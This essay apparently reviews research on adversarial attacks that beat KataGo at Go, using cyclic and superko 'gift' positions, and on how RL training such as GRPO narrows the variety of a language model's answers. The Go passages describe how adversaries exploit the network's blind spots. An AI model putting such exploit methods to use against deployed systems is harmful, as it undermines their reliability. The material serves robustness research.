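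In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, prevents the recapture. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids. In ordinary Go, the rule hardly ever affects which move is best, so training does little to make the network use that input. Switching to a different superko rule leaves the raw network's predictions in these positions unchanged, just as swapping the signal had no effect near the goals in the Frozen T-Maze. However, the rule rarely matters whoever is playing, so this may not be a case of policy confounding.

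### Rare data, architecture or search?

In the original defence, adding a small number of cyclic positions to otherwise ordinary training stopped an attack that had almost always worked. This supports the idea that the problem arises because such positions are rare in the training data.

Nine rounds with many more such games weren't enough, which is harder to explain. An adversary usually repeats one way of winning, so thousands of games against it may cover only a few kinds of cyclic position. The loops can differ in size, location and liberties, and in the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo's defence against one often failed against another. The number of cyclic positions in the data is therefore a poor measure of how well the data cover the variations.

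The vision transformer's defeats show that convolutional layers aren't necessary for the failure. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause, because playing only against itself may never expose some of a program's weaknesses. Their experiments can't distinguish this explanation from a more general weakness of deep learning.

Architecture still affects how vulnerable a network is to the adversary. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players, one with only convolutional blocks and one that alternated between convolutional and transformer blocks. They then started 720 games against the original adversary from positions where a loop had already formed. The adversary's success rate was 70.4% against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the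 mixed one. The mixed network was also much better at predicting which player would end up with the stones in the loop.

Both networks learned from the same data, so the architecture must account for the difference. But the adversary had trained against KataGo and couldn't adapt to the mixed network, which might do worse against one that could. The vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games at 512 visits to an adversary that couldn't adapt, but an adapted version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The convolutional network's losses also show that the weakness doesn't require self-play. If human games rarely contain large loops either, the lack of examples could explain the failure in both kinds of training.

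Ju and colleagues also tested the networks' internal representations on a different pattern, the ladder. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a distant stone can decide whether the group escapes. They froze each network and trained only a small new output to predict the result. Its predictions were correct for 59% of ladders with the convolutional network and 80% with the mixed one, so the mixed network's features contained more usable information about ladders. The same test on cyclic groups would show whether KataGo's features contain the information needed to judge them correctly.

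Search helps explain why the mistake persists, though it can't be the original cause, because the network misjudges these positions even without search. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggested that the attacks delay the collapse for so many moves that the network's evaluation shows no problem and the search hardly explores the losing line. The adversary's development fits this explanation, since its attacks began to work against longer searches only when the capture came at least three moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. Wang and colleagues found positions that KataGo couldn't solve even with a billion visits.

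The best-supported explanation for the original mistake is that cyclic positions were rare in the training data. The architecture affects how well the network generalizes to unfamiliar loops, and search corrects some of the remaining errors. A more direct test would be to train several identical networks from scratch on different amounts and kinds of cyclic positions.

### The defences in 2026

According to KataGo's training site, the main run began switching its self-play games to transformer networks in late August 2026, and these are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The site's updates include nothing about cyclic attacks, and there seems to be no published test of new adversaries against these networks. The vision transformer experiment is a reason not to assume that the switch has solved the problem.

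Ke Jie, a Go player with eight world titles, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing in a chaotic, foolish-looking way, even after giving the program a nine-stone advantage. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the remarks in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke didn't present any games against a particular version, so this is weak evidence about the newest networks.

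### How reinforcement learning concentrates answers

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token. In a common form of training on mathematics problems, the model writes several solutions to the same question. An automatic checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for this training, computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the rest of the group:

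advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58.

This training favours methods the model already uses often. Suppose one correct method has a probability of 30% and another 1%. In a group of 16 samples, the first appears about five times on average, while the second is missing from 85% of groups. Training regularly reinforces the first method, and as its probability grows, the second is likely to become even rarer.

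The usual measure of the effect is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and researchers average this over all the questions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on each of 100 questions. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@32 is about 97%. If training makes it certain to solve 60 of the questions and unable to solve the other 40, pass@1 rises to 60% while pass@32 falls to 60%.

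Real models show a milder version of this pattern. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies in which models trained with reinforcement learning often did worse than their starting models when k was large. The paper adds that an entropy bonus tends to vary individual tokens without producing different overall strategies.

A measure called diff@k shows the narrowing more directly by counting the distinct final answers among k attempts. It resembles counting distinct state-action pairs, except that it treats mathematically equivalent answers as the same. It also ignores the reasoning, so two methods that reach the same answer count once.

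### Less variety on unsolved questions

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) used both measures to follow two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, through training on mathematics problems. They counted all the answers each model had produced since training began and compared them with the same number of answers from that model before training.

At first, the model being trained solved new questions faster than the starting model. Later it fell behind, and by the end it had solved fewer of its training questions than the starting model had with the same number of attempts. It had also produced fewer distinct answers, even on questions it had never solved.

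The result for unsolved questions is surprising because GRPO gets no reward signal from them. If every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero. If training on one question had no effect on the others, the model would keep answering the unsolved questions as it did at the start. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety on solved questions carries over to unsolved ones. Since the same weights produce all the answers, an update that makes the model more consistent on one question can also make it more consistent on others. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions that remain unsolved can differ between the two models.

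Unlike the rarely visited states in the earlier experiments, these unsolved questions appear throughout training, but the model's attempts at them become less varied. Correct answers can then become too rare for the model to find and learn from.

Song and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding rare answers with the same 1/√N bonus as in the Four Rooms experiments, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. The bonus helped the model solve more training questions, but it didn't consistently improve test results. The researchers suspect that it led the model to repeat answers that had already turned out to be wrong.

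Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus for an answer is positive until its fourth appearance and negative after that. Another version penalised repeated answers within the same group, which gave a better balance between accuracy and variety at test time. Both versions beat ordinary training on nearly all test measures, averaged over three runs.

Hamid and colleagues instead score several attempts together, multiplying their average reward by a measure of how much the attempts differ. If identical attempts have a diversity of zero, four identical successes score zero, while two successes among four varied attempts can score up to 0.5. In grid worlds, a version of PPO with this objective solved more tasks and performed better under large changes to the starting state. Like Self-Trajectory Augmentation, this version requires an environment that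 can return to earlier states.

### Training on more varied solutions

Another approach is to widen a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. Models often first learn to imitate correct solutions, called traces, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tested whether the variety of these traces still matters after reinforcement learning.

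They described each trace by the kinds of reasoning steps it contained and their order. They then selected two sets of equal size from the same collection, one with traces as different as possible and one with similar traces. They trained a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on each set and gave both copies the same reinforcement learning.

The test used puzzles from 384 environments, each of which generates one type of puzzle at different levels of difficulty. The supervised traces came from 63 of these environments. On the other 321, the model trained on varied traces had a pass@8 16.9 percentage points higher. Both models had practised in all 384 environments during reinforcement learning, so the result shows that the early difference survived later training, not that the models could solve new types of puzzle.

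With eight attempts per question, the model trained on varied traces solved about 96% of the questions the other model solved, missing only 53, and solved another 1,133 that the other model missed. Training on varied traces therefore added many solutions and lost few, with implied totals of roughly 2,300 questions for that model and 1,220 for the other.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied traces give reinforcement learning more to work with. GRPO learns from a question only when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. For a group of G answers, the probability of this is

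P(mixed) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

Two models with the same average accuracy can have very different chances to learn. More than 99% of groups of eight attempts at a question contain both right and wrong answers if a model has a 50% chance on every question, but no groups do if it always solves half the questions and never solves the rest.

Before reinforcement learning, a model trained on varied mathematics traces produced mixed results on 54.7% of test questions, compared with 46.9% for a model trained on traces that resembled one another. The model trained on varied traces also had slightly lower average accuracy. This fits the explanation, but the test had only 64 questions, so the difference in mixed results is five questions.

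In a separate experiment, taking traces from twelve models instead of one raised pass@64 on new puzzles by about 18 points, with the number of traces held constant. Increasing the number of environments in the supervised data from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points. The variety of solutions can therefore matter more than the variety of tasks. Even when one model wrote all the traces, selecting varied ones raised average pass@8 by 3.4 to 6.2 points on ten mathematics benchmarks.

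The 16.9-point gain comes from a single run of each model and a comparison with traces chosen to be similar to one another, so the gain over randomly selected traces could be smaller. The measure of variety can also partly reflect differences in wording.

Neither Song and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues examined the models' internal representations. They measured only the answers, so a model may still have the information it needs to use a method it has abandoned. Freezing the features and retraining only the output layer on solutions that use that method would help show whether it does.
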